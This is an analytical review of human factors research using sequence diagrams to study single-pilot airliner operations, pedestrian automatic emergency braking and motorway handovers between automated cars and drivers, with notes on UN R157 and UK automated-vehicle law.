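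The ground pilot is an imperfect replacement for a second pilot in the cockpit. The proposal includes copies of the map and system displays at the ground station, but doesn't mention the view from the cockpit. A ground pilot could therefore notice that the aircraft had taken the wrong taxiway, but might not notice a vehicle parked beside the correct one.

### Checking that nothing has gone missing

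Huddlestone and colleagues paired the sequence diagrams with a work domain analysis, a map that connects a system's purposes to its equipment through five levels. The top level is the overall purpose, here getting the aircraft to the gate. The second is the values by which people judge success, such as safety and efficiency. The third is the general functions that serve the purpose, the fourth is what each piece of equipment can do, and the fifth is the equipment itself. For example, a head-up display (equipment) can show turning points (what it does), which helps the pilot follow the route (a function) safely and efficiently (values) to the gate (the purpose).

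Reading up the map from any item shows why it is there, and reading down shows how the system achieves it. The map doesn't follow a particular sequence of events, so it complements the diagram, which does. It also helps analysts check whether a task is redundant. If an analyst wants to delete the reply to a speed call, for example, the map should show which functions the reply serves and whether anything else also serves them.

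In the taxiing study, the one-pilot map has new equipment at the bottom and, on the level above, two new entries for selecting the taxiing displays and entering the route. The upper levels stay the same. This is only partly reassuring, because the analysts made the second map by revising the first from the bottom up, so they were likely to leave the top alone unless they found a reason to change it. The map can show that somebody or something still performs a function such as lookout, but not that one pilot with an infrared display performs it as well as two pilots.

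### Knowledge in people and instruments

The monitoring pilot also holds some of the knowledge needed to land the aircraft. Sorensen, Stanton and Banks (2011) used sequence diagrams to analyse landing, a task that neither pilot could do well from memory alone. For example, an airliner extends its flaps in stages as it slows down. One pilot may ask for a setting, the other moves the lever, and a gauge shows where the flaps actually are. Knowing that the flaps are in the right position depends on both pilots, the gauge, and the words and glances that connect them. Researchers call this distributed situation awareness, meaning that the awareness belongs to the whole system rather than to one person.

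On this view, removing a pilot also removes some of the system's knowledge and the conversations that kept the rest up to date. To estimate the effect of this loss, Stanton and colleagues modelled four ways of flying with one pilot, mapped which people and machines would have to interact in each, and compared the resulting networks with that of an ordinary two-pilot crew. They found that a crew split between the air and the ground could be at least as resilient as two pilots in the cockpit, judging by the shape of the network. They also proposed a "system mirror", a copy of the aircraft's settings kept on the ground, which would preserve the last known state if the data link failed.

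*The Training of Operators in SPO* (Schmid and Stanton, 2019) reports that several system analyses had ruled out a single pilot with no ground support because this option was less resilient to safety and security problems. None of the remaining concepts was best on every human factors question. Network models can show that a connection exists, but they don't measure how quickly a ground pilot watching several aircraft would notice that one needed help.

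### Mental workload

Huddlestone and colleagues say the "major shortcoming" of sequence diagrams is that they cannot show mental effort, and neither can the work domain analysis. This seriously limits a study of single-pilot flying, because one of the main questions is whether the remaining pilot will have too much to do.

In simulator trials that Harris reviews, pilots flew an Airbus A320 approach and landing alone. Their workload was not significantly higher than usual in normal conditions, but it was higher in turbulence and when something went wrong, and they also made more errors. A diagram could miss this difference, because an analyst might draw almost the same boxes for an approach in calm air as for one in turbulence.

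Clock times would help a little. If the tasks in a lane take 40 seconds and the pilot has 30, the allocation has failed, whatever the pilot's abilities. But tasks that fit the available time can still overload the pilot, and no timeline will show that.

Huddlestone and colleagues want the diagrams to show likely workload, so that designers can see where the pilot would need help and decide in advance which tasks to move. They also suggest using the diagrams to plan how on-board automation should take over tasks when it detects that workload has passed a set limit. This differs from the start of their paper, where they argue that good analysis at the design stage could settle the allocation and so keep the automation simple. A fixed allocation is easier to build and learn, but a designer who can't estimate workload can't reliably predict when it will fail.

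Harris describes work on such systems, which estimate workload from physiological signals, flight conditions and other data. Some would use partly scripted "plays" that hand a set of tasks to the automation in an emergency and that the pilot can modify. An analyst could draw each play as a sequence diagram. The diagram would need a step in which the pilot learns which tasks the automation has taken over, because otherwise the handover could cause mode confusion during the emergency.

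Help from the ground has looked promising in trials. With a harbour pilot, workload on the flight deck stayed within acceptable limits, and the harbour pilots had little to do. NASA also found that crews could manage simulated diversions and emergencies with a remote pilot's help. In NASA's trials, each aircraft in trouble had its own ground pilot, so the results don't show how many aircraft one person can support.

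### Reduced crews in 2025 and 2026

Manufacturers have approached the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) about two kinds of operation. In extended minimum-crew operations, one pilot flies alone during the cruise while the other rests. In single-pilot operations, only one pilot is on board from take-off to landing. Airbus has said it is developing technology for a single pilot and has suggested its A350 freighter as a candidate. Embraer first hoped to offer single-pilot capability by 2020, then by 2025. In 2023 Harris reported suggestions that cargo flights might start in the early 2030s and passenger flights later that decade.

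In June 2025 European rules still required two pilots on commercial jets and on any commercial aircraft with more than nine passenger seats. EASA had begun work on rules for extended minimum-crew operations (eMCOs) and had commissioned a research project on the risks. In *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) found that when one pilot was alone in the cruise and systems failed, automation did not sufficiently make up for the missing pilot. In *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs*, Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck (2025) concluded that several significant problems need solving before single-pilot operations (SiPOs), in which one pilot flies alone throughout, could be as safe as flying with two. Manufacturers had disclosed few details of their planned systems, so the researchers often couldn't judge whether the equipment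 would work. They concluded that nobody has shown single-pilot airliners to be safe enough, which leaves open whether somebody could.

EASA was also preparing for more automation generally. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that by September 2026 the agency was moving towards requirements for AI in particular areas of aviation.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) withdrew exemptions that had let one pilot fly some small jets, Cessna Citation models certified for two. The agency cited safety concerns and "widespread noncompliance" with the old rules (Godlewski, 2026, *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization*). The change took effect on 29 September 2026 and covers the Citation I, II and V, among others (Htin, 2026, *FAA Ends Single-pilot Exemptions for Several Cessna Aircraft*). Researchers have pointed to small jets as a source of experience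 for single-pilot airliners, so their record matters to the argument.

Unions oppose both kinds of reduced crew. In December 2026 the International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF) joined a campaign led by pilots' associations to keep at least two pilots on the flight deck of every passenger aircraft. In the ITF's *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight*, the president of the Air Line Pilots Association argues that two pilots check each other's work, share the workload when something goes wrong and can take over from each other. The unions have an interest in protecting jobs, as manufacturers do in selling aircraft, but EASA's researchers raised the same issues as the unions.

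Huddlestone and colleagues anticipated the first of these concerns well in their sequence diagrams. They found that checking and monitoring made up most of the second pilot's work, and they assigned each check to somebody or something else. Rutten and colleagues doubt that automation can take over all of this work. An aircraft system might cross-check a predictable task, but many decisions are less predictable, and a pilot who checks their own decision may repeat the mistake. In one of the cruise project's simulator scenarios, a pilot flying alone chose the wrong airport for a diversion, and nobody corrected the error until the resting pilot returned and they reviewed the decision together.

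Incapacitation is harder to see in a diagram, because the analyst normally assumes that the person in each lane can act. Stanton and colleagues gave the ground station remote control for such cases, though they thought the risk was small. Between 1993 and 1998, American airline pilots had 39 recorded incapacitations and 11 lesser impairments in flight, and only two of these 50 events led to accidents, neither fatal. But airliners carry a second pilot, so the figures are weak evidence of what would have happened without one.

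Rutten and colleagues give a more worrying comparison from the 1980s. On scheduled American airline flights, the other pilot recovered the aircraft safely in all 51 recorded cases of incapacitation. On charter and other on-demand flights, there were 32 cases and 32 deaths, with all the deaths on single-pilot flights. They also cite a survey in which pilots noticed a colleague's "subtle incapacitation" about twice per thousand flight hours. The survey didn't define the term, and the answers probably include many reports of tiredness.

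(The two groups disagree about how rare complete incapacitation is. Rutten and colleagues take a rate of 0.45 per 10 million flight hours from the same American study that Stanton and colleagues use. The figures in Stanton and colleagues imply about 4.5, so one of them has probably misplaced a decimal point.)

Someone or something also has to notice that the pilot is ill. In one simulation study, a fellow pilot took an average of 90 seconds to notice, which might be acceptable in the cruise but is far too long just after take-off or before landing. Existing sensors are less accurate than a colleague, who can see that a pilot is sweating and ask what is wrong. Rutten and colleagues conclude that a single-pilot airliner would in practice have to be able to fly itself, including landing at an airport it had selected. The pilot would then spend most of the flight monitoring and would mainly be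 needed to make decisions when something unexpected happened. Long quiet periods could make the pilot bored or drowsy before a sudden rise in workload, and a diagram of a busy take-off doesn't show that risk.

The taxiing study identified the need for reliable communication between the pilot and the ground, but its proposed solution also relies on satellite navigation. Jamming and false signals had become a serious concern for aviation by 2025. An analyst could redraw the sequence without the map to see whether the ground pilot could still help.

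The cruise proposals raise a handover problem that the take-off and taxiing diagrams don't cover. If an engine fails while one pilot is asleep, the flying pilot has to deal with it alone at first. The resting pilot may think less clearly for up to 35 minutes after waking, and then needs a briefing before taking part in decisions. In simulator trials, most participants found it hard to keep to the recovery period, and several thought a fixed wait unrealistic in a real emergency, especially if the resting pilot was the captain. A sequence diagram of this handover would show a long delay in the resting pilot's lane alongside many steps in the flying pilot's lane.

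## Automatic braking for pedestrians at four levels of automation

The single-pilot studies removed one person from a crew of two, whereas car engineers keep the one driver and add automation a piece at a time. Banks, Stanton and Harvey (2014), in *Sub-systems on the road to vehicle automation*, used sequence diagrams to study how these additions change the driver's job, taking as their example a pedestrian who steps into the road. *Human Factors Considerations in the Design and Development of Highly Automated Driving*, a doctoral thesis by Banks (2016), sets out the four-level comparison with its diagrams and then tests some of the ideas on drivers.

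A car with pedestrian automatic emergency braking (AEB) uses radar and a camera to detect people, tracks their movements and calculates the risk of hitting them. If the risk is high enough, the car brakes by itself. Some versions sound a warning first.

The four levels are manual driving (level 1), decision support (level 4), automated decision-making (level 8) and full automation (level 10). They come from a ten-level scale by the human factors researchers Endsley and Kaber, which is separate from the SAE levels.

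| Level | Who detects the pedestrian | Who decides | Who brakes | What crosses between driver and car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual driving | Driver | Driver | Driver | Braking or steering, from driver to car |
| Decision support | Warning system | Driver | Driver | A warning to the driver; braking or steering to the car |
| Automated decision-making | AEB system | Driver, or the AEB system if the driver does not respond | Driver or AEB system | The same, plus a check on whether the driver has responded |
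| Full automation | AEB system, while the driver also watches | AEB system | AEB system | A warning to the driver |

In the manual diagram, the driver watches other road users and tries to anticipate what they will do. When the pedestrian steps out, the driver notices and decides whether any action is needed. If it is, the driver considers whether braking would be appropriate, then, if not, swerving, and finally both together. A "yes" to any of these three options leads to the pedals or the wheel, and from there an arrow crosses to the vehicle's lane. The final question has an arrow for "yes" but none for "no", so the diagram doesn't cover a case where none of the three responses is appropriate.

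Decision support adds a lane for the collision warning system, which monitors the road, detects the pedestrian and sounds a warning once the risk passes a threshold. The driver hears the warning, works out what it means and decides whether it is valid. The driver then faces the same four questions as before. The warning doesn't indicate where the pedestrian is, so the driver still has to look.

Automated decision-making keeps all of these steps. The AEB system also prepares the brakes, waits for the driver, and brakes as hard as it can if the driver does nothing. It cannot distinguish a driver who hears the warning, judges it to be false and carries on from a driver who never heard it. Neither gives the car any input, so it brakes in both cases.

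Under full automation, the system does the braking while the driver monitors both the system and the road. Banks expects the driver to step in if the system misses a pedestrian or misjudges someone's path. However, the driver's lane contains no braking or steering step, so the diagram lacks the connector that would show this intervention.

Banks also drew up a conventional allocation table, which divides the task into seven functions, from monitoring to responding, and assigns each to the driver, the automation or both. At the automated decision-making level, the table assigns detecting, recognising, deciding, selecting a response and carrying it out to the automation alone. The sequence diagram, however, shows the driver still working through every decision while the automation waits for the outcome. An engineer who had only the table might conclude that the driver had little left to do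 except watch and anticipate.

### Does a longer lane mean more work?

Stanton and colleagues later summarised the result by saying that both middle levels "involved the driver in more work than driving manually". Banks is more cautious in the thesis, saying that decision support is unlikely to reduce the driver's workload, because the driver does the same processing as before and must also deal with a warning. At the next level, Banks puts more of the workload on the AEB system than on the driver. Overall, Banks thinks workload will "quite possibly" rise. These statements can all be true, since the AEB system could do most of the work in an emergency while the driver also had more tasks than before.

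Banks gives no step counts for the four diagrams, so the counts here are by eye. The driver's lane has about ten boxes in manual driving, twelve or thirteen at each of the middle levels, and five under full automation. The middle levels lose the box for detecting the pedestrian and gain boxes for hearing, interpreting and judging the warning.

Many of these boxes are alternatives, so no driver would go through all of them. A driver who simply brakes passes through five boxes in manual driving and seven at either middle level. By this measure the middle levels are still longer, but full automation, with five boxes, is no shorter than manual driving. The diagrams don't show mental effort, so we can't tell from these counts whether judging a warning is harder than spotting a pedestrian unaided.

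The manual lane probably leaves out some work too. In a pilot study with three drivers, one hit a pedestrian in the simulator, apparently while checking the speedometer, which has no lane in any of the four diagrams.

A more serious problem is that the diagrams describe different drivers. The driver is alert and motivated in the manual diagram but has failed to notice the hazard in the two middle ones. Without automation, the inattentive driver's diagram would show only the pedestrian stepping out and the car hitting them. The extra boxes at the middle levels represent the driver's chance to prevent the collision. An alert driver might brake before the risk reached the warning threshold, and would then have no warning to interpret.

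The comparison identifies new tasks that designers have to account for. For example, if drivers have to judge whether a warning is valid, they need a quick way to tell. The comparison doesn't show that a warning makes an emergency harder for the same driver.

### What drivers did in the simulator

Banks tested 48 drivers in a simulator built around a Jaguar saloon. Each made four ten-minute drives through a town at about 50 km/h: one without assistance, one with a warning only, one with automatic emergency braking (AEB) and a warning, and one with AEB and no warning. Each drive included five emergencies, for a total of 240 per condition. The experimenter paused the simulation after each emergency and asked the driver to explain what had happened. The study didn't include full automation, and the drivers didn't rate their workload, so it can't establish whether the middle levels are more demanding.

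The driver has very little time to respond. At 50 km/h, the warning sounded when the car was 2.19 seconds from the pedestrian, and automatic emergency braking started at 1.66 seconds. In that half-second, according to the diagram, the driver hears the warning, interprets it, judges whether it is valid, decides that action is needed, chooses braking and presses the pedal. Hardly anybody could do all that in time. A column of times beside the diagram's lanes would have made the problem obvious.

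| | No assistance | Warning only | AEB with warning | AEB without warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergencies | 240 | 240 | 240 | 240 |
| Collisions | 47 | 41 | 7 | 6 |
| Driver braked before AEB | – | – | 82 | 137 |

(The thesis labels its collision figures as percentages of drivers, but 19.58% of 48 drivers isn't a whole number of people. It is exactly 47 out of 240 emergencies, and the other figures fit in the same way.)

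Adding a warning to manual driving prevented few collisions, while AEB prevented most of them. Surprisingly, the bottom row shows that drivers braked before the AEB system less often when they also had a warning. Both AEB systems started braking at the same point, so the drivers with a warning must have been slower to brake.

This would be expected if drivers spent time interpreting the warning, as in the diagram, but their comments suggest another explanation. With the warning, drivers made more comments about failing to see the pedestrian (69, against 21 without it) and fewer about anticipating trouble (46 against 63). Many of them seem to have been looking ahead less carefully because they expected the car to alert them. The warning never failed during the trial, so this expectation was reasonable. If this explanation is right, the warning reduced drivers' work, and they braked more slowly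 as a result.

Banks and Stanton also used the drivers' accounts to map which kinds of thought led to which others, such as from noticing a threat to choosing a response. They concluded in *Contrasting models of driver behaviour in emergencies using retrospective verbalisations* (2015) that automation weakens these links. One of their measures was density, the number of different links found divided by the number possible. Counting each direction separately, n kinds of thought have n(n − 1) possible links. Manual driving had seven kinds of thought and 31 of the 42 possible links, a density of 0.74. The assisted drives had two more kinds, noticing that the automation had engaged and relying on it. Their densities were 0.47 with the warning only, 0.60 with AEB and a warning, and 0.57 with AEB alone.

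Much of this drop comes from adding two kinds of thought, which raises the number of possible links from 42 to 72. Even if all 31 original links had remained and no new ones had appeared, density would have fallen to 0.43. The total number of transitions in the drivers' accounts is better evidence for weaker links. It fell from 1,017 in manual driving to between 886 and 964 with assistance, but this is a modest fall, and it doesn't measure effort either.

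### From operator to monitor

The extra work lasts a few seconds in an emergency, but it can last a whole journey if the car also steers and controls its speed. *Hands and Feet Free Driving*, a 2014 conference paper by Banks and Stanton, includes a sequence diagram for a car that combines lane keeping and automatic braking with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the vehicle in front. The driver no longer has to touch the pedals or the wheel, but must still monitor the road and each of the automated systems. Banks and Stanton argue that the driver remains involved, because drivers are still responsible for safety and will keep receiving information from the car and the road whether they want it or not. The highest level of Endsley and Kaber's scale, by contrast, removes the person from the task.

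A driver can receive information without paying attention to it, and Banks and Stanton distinguish four driver states. An active driver controls the car and may be either engaged in driving or doing it without much thought. A passive driver has handed over control and may likewise be engaged or not. The diagram shows the same monitoring box whether a passive driver is watching closely or has stopped paying attention. In one experiment that Banks and Stanton cite, half the drivers on a simulated automated highway failed to take back control after a malfunction because they believed the system would deal with it. A later study, however, found that drivers of a highly automated car looked at the road more when traffic was heavy.

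Carmakers can try to monitor the driver's attention with a camera. Oliver Carsten, a professor of transport safety at the University of Leeds, objects that hands-off driving then depends on the camera system catching every lapse, which he considers impossible. A driver may also look at the road without taking in what is there.

Banks and Stanton's remedy is to have the driver give commands, so that the job is closer to supervising than to watching. Banks developed this into a design for motorways in which the car steers, controls its speed and offers to change lanes, and the driver accepts or ignores the offer. The thesis does publish link counts for this design. Over a lane change, the driver sends or receives 16 of the 31 messages that pass between the driver, the display, the road and the parts of the car. Some of these messages are only things the driver sees or feels, but by this count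 the driver is still the busiest participant, even with hands and feet free.

Banks then tested a prototype on the M40 motorway with 32 employees of the company that sponsored the research. This time the drivers rated their workload, using the NASA Task Load Index questionnaire. The median score was 42 with the automation and 26.5 without it, and mental demand, time pressure, effort and frustration were all higher with it. This is the most direct evidence that partial automation can add work, but it comes from a different task, and all the drivers were using the system for the first time. Other road trials with a commercial system found low workload, with ratings that varied with the road and the driver's experience. Practice may therefore remove much of the extra load, although drivers who find the job easy may also have stopped monitoring.

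The M40 drivers showed signs of both problems. Although they had been told to remain in control, they took their hands off the wheel in 41 of 96 automated manoeuvres. Seven drivers needed a prompt from the safety driver in the passenger seat before they responded to a warning to take the wheel. Two thought the car had offered a lane change when it wasn't safe. Judging these offers was a new task for the driver, much like judging whether a collision warning was valid. Banks recommended removing the offers, since drivers could already start an automatic lane change with the indicator, and the company agreed.

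## Handing a car back to its driver on a motorway

The drivers in Banks's road trial had to keep watching the road while the car steered. Researchers at the universities of Southampton and Cambridge worked with Jaguar Land Rover on how to help drivers start driving again after they have been allowed to look away, answer email or play a game. According to the University of Southampton, the largest gap in knowledge about automated cars is how drivers will react to automation and how to design their interaction with it.

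*Modelling Automation–Human Driver Handovers Using Operator Event Sequence Diagrams* (Stanton, Brown and colleagues, 2021) presents the team's design as a diagram with ten lanes. The diagram covers a planned handover on a British motorway. The car is working normally, and the driver needs to take over only because their exit is coming up.

### From workshop to prototype

The team started with workshops of human factors specialists and automotive engineers, similar to those that produced the storyboards for their four-lane diagram. They used the ten-lane diagram to work through each stage on paper and check that the driver's steps and the car's steps fitted together. After that, they built prototype displays and tested them with people in a driving simulator.

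Stanton and colleagues report "some iteration" between diagram and prototype before they settled on the final displays, but they don't list the changes. Each stage can catch a different kind of mistake. A designer can quickly see from the diagram that the driver has to answer a question no display has shown, but needs a prototype to find out that nobody can read the question in time.

An important difference between the two diagrams is that the driver in the four-lane version hears about a hazard and repeats the words aloud, while the driver in the ten-lane version answers questions. *An evaluation of inclusive dialogue-based interfaces for the takeover of control* (Politis et al., 2018) had tested both methods in a simulator, along with a plain countdown. Drivers of a wide range of ages accepted the countdown most readily, followed by the questions. They liked repetition least, even with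 extra visual and tactile cues. The ten-lane design therefore uses a more popular method than the four-lane design, though not the most popular one tested.

Drivers can also take part before there is a prototype to criticise. For *Designing Interactions in Automated Vehicles*, Clark (2020) held workshops where learners and more experienced drivers designed their own handovers. The project finished with a test of an automated assistant. Clark, who also co-wrote the ten-lane paper, argues that the driver and the assistant should pass messages to each other like co-drivers.

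The simulator study used the Wizard of Oz method, in which a hidden person operates what the participant takes to be automation. An experimenter at a desk behind the car listened to the driver's answers and judged whether they were right. This let the team test the dialogue without building a speech recogniser, but a person carried out one of the steps in the automation's lane of the diagram. A production car would have to understand the driver's answer and know the correct one. It can easily get its own speed and fuel range, but to check the colour of the vehicle in front, it needs a camera that can identify colours reliably at dusk and in rain.

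### From orange to blue and back

The journey begins with the driver in control and the cabin lit orange. When the car detects that the road is suitable, it offers to take over. In the simulator, the offer consisted of text, an icon, a spoken message and two flashing green buttons on the steering wheel.

To accept, the driver presses both buttons at once with their thumbs. The displays show "Automation Activated" and then "The car is in control", and the lighting turns from orange to blue. The driver can now pick up a tablet.

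The satellite navigation system already has the driver's exit, so the car can plan ahead. The car alerts the driver five minutes, two minutes and one minute before the handover begins, then tells the driver to get ready. The driver puts the tablet away and returns to position, much as in the four-lane design.

The car then asks a series of questions, aloud and on the screens. Stanton and colleagues give as examples how fast the car is going, which lane it is in, what colour the vehicle in front is, how much fuel range is left, and whether there is a bend ahead. The car goes on to the next question when the driver answers correctly. If the driver answers wrongly or not at all, it repeats the question up to twice, then goes on even without a correct answer.

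After the last question, the car asks the driver to take control. The driver puts both hands on the wheel and a foot on the accelerator, and presses the same two buttons. The lighting goes back to orange, and the car announces "Automation deactivated", followed by "You are in control".

The buttons improve on the four-lane design, where a spoken answer was the only sign that the driver was ready. They sit at the ten-to-two position on the wheel, so a driver who presses both with their thumbs almost certainly has both hands in place. Pressing them still doesn't show where the driver's feet or eyes are.

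Using the same action to hand over and take back control is easy to learn, but it risks mode confusion. A driver who is already in control but believes the car is driving may press the buttons to take over and, if automation is available, hand control to the car by mistake. The lighting and messages have to make this error unlikely and quick to correct.

The published sequence gives times for the advance notices but not for the questions. Stanton and colleagues suggest that future diagrams could include minimum, median and maximum handover times, which would help designers estimate how early a handover must start. For example, if each question and answer takes eight seconds, five questions take 40 seconds. A driver who gets every answer wrong hears each question three times, which takes two minutes. At the motorway speed limit of 70 miles per hour, the car travels about 2.3 miles in two minutes.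 The get-ready message would have to come even earlier, because the driver also needs time to put down the tablet and to change lanes after taking control.

### What each display lane specifies

Apart from the driver's and the automation's, most of the lanes belong to the displays. Each medium has its own lane, so a display's designer can read down that lane to see everything the display has to do. The table lists the main tasks and some decisions that the sequence leaves open.

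| Display | What it does in the sequence | What its designer still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Instrument cluster, behind the steering wheel | Offers automation, names the mode, shows the questions and confirms who is in control | How to show a question without hiding the speed |
| Head-up display, in the windscreen | Gives the same messages | How to fit them in without blocking the view of the road |
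| Centre console screen | Gives the same messages | What happens to anything else the driver has open there |
| Ambient lighting | Helps to announce that automation is available; shows orange for manual and blue for automated driving | How to signal "available" without suggesting that the mode has changed |
| Seat vibration | Prompts the driver when the handover begins | How strong it must be for drivers to notice it on a rough road |
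| Speech | Offers automation, asks the questions and confirms the return to manual driving | Whether to turn down music or interrupt a phone call |

Reading a whole lane helps a designer see everything a component has to do. For example, a designer who knew only that the ambient lights should be orange or blue might miss that they also help announce that automation is available. If the lights turned blue for this announcement, the driver might let go of the wheel before pressing the buttons.

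Reading across the page shows whether the displays agree. When the driver takes control, the lights, screens and speech should all change together. If the lights turn orange while the cluster still reads "The car is in control", the driver gets contradictory information about who is in control. Separate lanes let designers see every display that needs to change at a given moment, although engineers still have to make the software change them on time.

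When the car returns to manual driving, it announces "Automation deactivated" before "You are in control". If the first phrase takes two seconds to say, the car travels about 60 metres under manual control before the more useful phrase begins. The delay probably does no harm to a driver who pressed the two buttons on purpose, but a driver who pressed them by mistake needs to hear "You are in control" first.

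The screens can differ in appearance. The team later fitted the interface to a Jaguar I-Pace, where the head-up display was a strip of 1,000 by 250 pixels and the centre console was a 14-inch screen. All three screens showed the driving mode and the time left until the handover, but only the two larger ones also had a coloured frame to indicate the mode.

### Questions or a countdown?

Some carmakers simply count down to the moment when the driver becomes responsible for the car. Stanton and colleagues object that a countdown does not ensure that the driver knows enough to take over when it ends. They cite the crashes of a Tesla and an Uber test car whose drivers were not aware of what was happening outside. They base their alternative on handovers between people, in which the person leaving tells the next person what they need to know. Clark's thesis reviews such handovers in high-risk shift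 work, where techniques include standard protocols and two-way spoken exchanges.

The ten-lane design still has a countdown to the questions, with notices at five minutes, two minutes and one minute. Once the questions begin, the driver sets the pace.

Some questions reveal more about a driver's awareness than others. A driver can read the speed and fuel range off the dashboard without looking at the road, but has to look outside to name the colour of the vehicle in front. Somebody who says "yes" to the question about a bend may be guessing. Even if a driver gets every answer wrong, the car moves on after the third attempt at each question and still asks the driver to take control at the end. Unlike a countdown, the questions give drivers a reason to look around, but they don't guarantee that drivers know what is going on.

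Stanton and colleagues let drivers take manual control at any point, because it would be dangerous to withhold control until the driver answered the questions correctly. A driver who looks up and sees debris in the lane shouldn't have to state the fuel range before steering around it. One driver in the simulator skipped the questions entirely.

That freedom is also the main weakness of the questions, because a driver in a hurry will skip them, and after a few months of commuting many drivers may be in a hurry. Each participant in the main trials handed over and took back control twelve times, about as often as a commuter would in six working days with one handover per trip, so the novelty may not have worn off. In the earlier test, drivers preferred the countdown because it was shorter and simpler, and these advantages should matter more with repetition.

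The team could reduce the problem by changing the order of the questions. Speed comes first in their list of examples, so a driver who gave up after one question might have looked only at the dashboard. If the car first asked about something on the road ahead, even an impatient driver would have a reason to look there. The diagram should also have an arrow to manual control from every step of the dialogue. Stanton and colleagues propose adding such early takeovers to future diagrams, which so far have mostly shown everybody following the procedure.

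### A driver who never responds

The loop in the four-lane excerpt could repeat forever, but the ten-lane design limits how many times each question is repeated. If the driver never takes control, Stanton and colleagues say, the car stays on the motorway past the driver's exit until it runs out of fuel or road. It then pulls over and stops on the hard shoulder. On a smart motorway, where the hard shoulder may be in use as a traffic lane, the car stops in an emergency refuge area.

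This works well for a driver absorbed in a game, who misses their exit and can turn round at the next one. But if the driver has had a stroke, the car could carry them for almost three hours before it stopped, given 200 miles of range and enough motorway.

The dialogue gives the car some evidence to tell these cases apart. A driver who gives wrong answers is at least awake, while one who stays silent through five questions, each asked three times, may be seriously ill. The protocol treats missed and wrong answers the same. A designer could add a branch for a driver who neither speaks nor touches the controls, in which the car stops at the next safe place and calls for help.

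### Who has to watch the road?

Stanton and colleagues describe their car as SAE level 4. In a later account of a trial on the M40 motorway, the team describes almost the same journey in much the same words but calls the car level 3. The University of Southampton's project page also refers to level 3.

While the automation is on, the car monitors the road at both level 3 and level 4. The levels differ when the car is handing back control, because only a level 4 car has to cope if the driver doesn't respond. The branch in which the car drives on and eventually parks itself therefore makes sense only for level 4. Engineers who relied on this branch in a level 3 car would be assuming an ability that the car might not have.

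The diagram was for a driver who could look away from the road, but the drivers who tested it in the M40 trial had to keep watching. Their car used ordinary adaptive cruise control and lane keeping, with the usual warnings to hold the wheel removed so that it would feel like level 3. The team told participants to pay as much attention as if they were driving, and gave them a spoken memory task because playing with a tablet would have been too dangerous. A safety driver sat beside them.

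### What the law requires

A car's request that the driver take over is legally called a transition demand. UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, the closest approved equivalent of the car in the diagram. According to the copy published by MarkLines, an automotive information service, the system must manage all situations while it is active, including failures, and the driver must always be able to override it. If the driver doesn't respond properly to a transition demand, the car must be able to stop.

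The car must also switch off whatever the driver is watching on its built-in displays as soon as it issues the demand, so the centre console lane would have to show a film stopping. The rule doesn't cover a loose tablet like the one in the simulator. The team's design could show an alert on the tablet, but only if the driver had chosen that setting.

The timing of the demand depends on the reason for it. Under the regulation as first adopted in 2020, reaching a motorway exit is a planned event, so the car has to issue the demand early enough to stop before the exit if the driver does nothing. For an unplanned event or a fault, it has to issue the demand as soon as it detects the problem. In either case, the car has to wait at least ten seconds after the demand before it begins to stop by itself, unless there is a severe failure.

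The team's car would break the rule about planned events, because it carries an unresponsive driver past the exit. One question and answer could also use up most of the ten-second minimum. A carmaker that wanted to ask all five questions would have to start before the formal demand or give the driver much more than ten seconds.

The United Nations has recorded amendments to the regulation in every year from 2021 to 2026. The most important for motorways came in 2022 and are listed in *UN R157* (2022) on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations. They raised the top speed from 60 km/h to 130 km/h and added rules for changing lanes. A car covers 167 metres in ten seconds at 60 km/h and 361 metres at 130 km/h. A supplement described in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2025) mostly concerned lane changes.

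In May 2026 the UK proposed replacing the word "override" with "deactivate" in the regulation's introduction, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026). The two words could mean different things in a sequence diagram. A driver who briefly overrides the steering might expect the automation to resume, whereas a driver who deactivates the automation has to keep driving. The diagram should show whether the automation resumes and how the driver finds out.

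In June 2026 a UN forum approved a broader regulation, the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The United Nations (2026) sent the draft, numbered 185, to the countries concerned on 30 July. It will take effect after six months unless more than a fifth of them object, so it was not yet in force in early December 2026.

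The new rules distinguish between systems that rely on a fallback user, a person who must take over on request, and systems that don't. SAE has proposed that the accompanying guidance require both kinds to aim to stop in a safe place when they leave the conditions they are designed for (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026)). The team's level 4 car would arguably meet this requirement, since it stays in suitable conditions as long as the motorway continues.

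China has gone further for level 3. According to GlobalAutoRegs, its new national standard requires a level 3 car to perform a "minimum risk maneuver" if the user fails to take over. The standard applies to new types of vehicle from July 2027 and to all types a year later. Under such rules, the diagram for even a level 3 car needs a branch for a driver who doesn't respond.

### Transition demands in British law

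Under Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, which doesn't use the SAE levels, a car travels autonomously only if nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. A car whose driver has to watch the road therefore doesn't qualify as self-driving, even if its maker calls it that.

The Act defines a transition demand as a demand that the person take control by the end of a set period, called the transition period. The Act doesn't specify the period's length in seconds, but it must be long enough for the person to prepare and take over. The car must keep driving safely and legally during the period. It must alert the person again when the period ends, and deal safely with the situation if they still haven't taken control.

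By this definition, it isn't clear which step in the team's diagram is the demand. The notices at five, two and one minutes only announce that the handover will begin. "Get ready" comes closer, but it is an instruction to prepare, and the request to take control comes after the questions. Neither "Get ready" nor that request has a deadline in the published protocol, because the driver sets the pace. To turn the design into a lawful transition demand, a carmaker would have to choose the step at which timing starts, set a time limit and add the second alert.

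Anyone who might legally use the car, including people with disabilities, also has to be able to perceive the demand. The ten-lane design does better than a purely spoken dialogue, because a deaf driver can read the messages and feel the seat vibrate. But the driver's replies are all spoken, so a driver who can't speak would need another way to answer. A colour-blind driver might also get the colour of the car ahead wrong despite having looked carefully.

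While an authorised system is driving, the Act calls the person in the driving position the user-in-charge. The following answers for each stage of the journey come from its rules on prosecution, in *Part 2 Criminal liability for vehicle use* (2024), which don't cover who pays for any damage.

| Moment | Who or what is driving | Is the person immune from prosecution for how the car drives? |
|---|---|---|
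| Before automation is on | Driver | No |
| Automation is on and the car has made no demand | Car | Yes |
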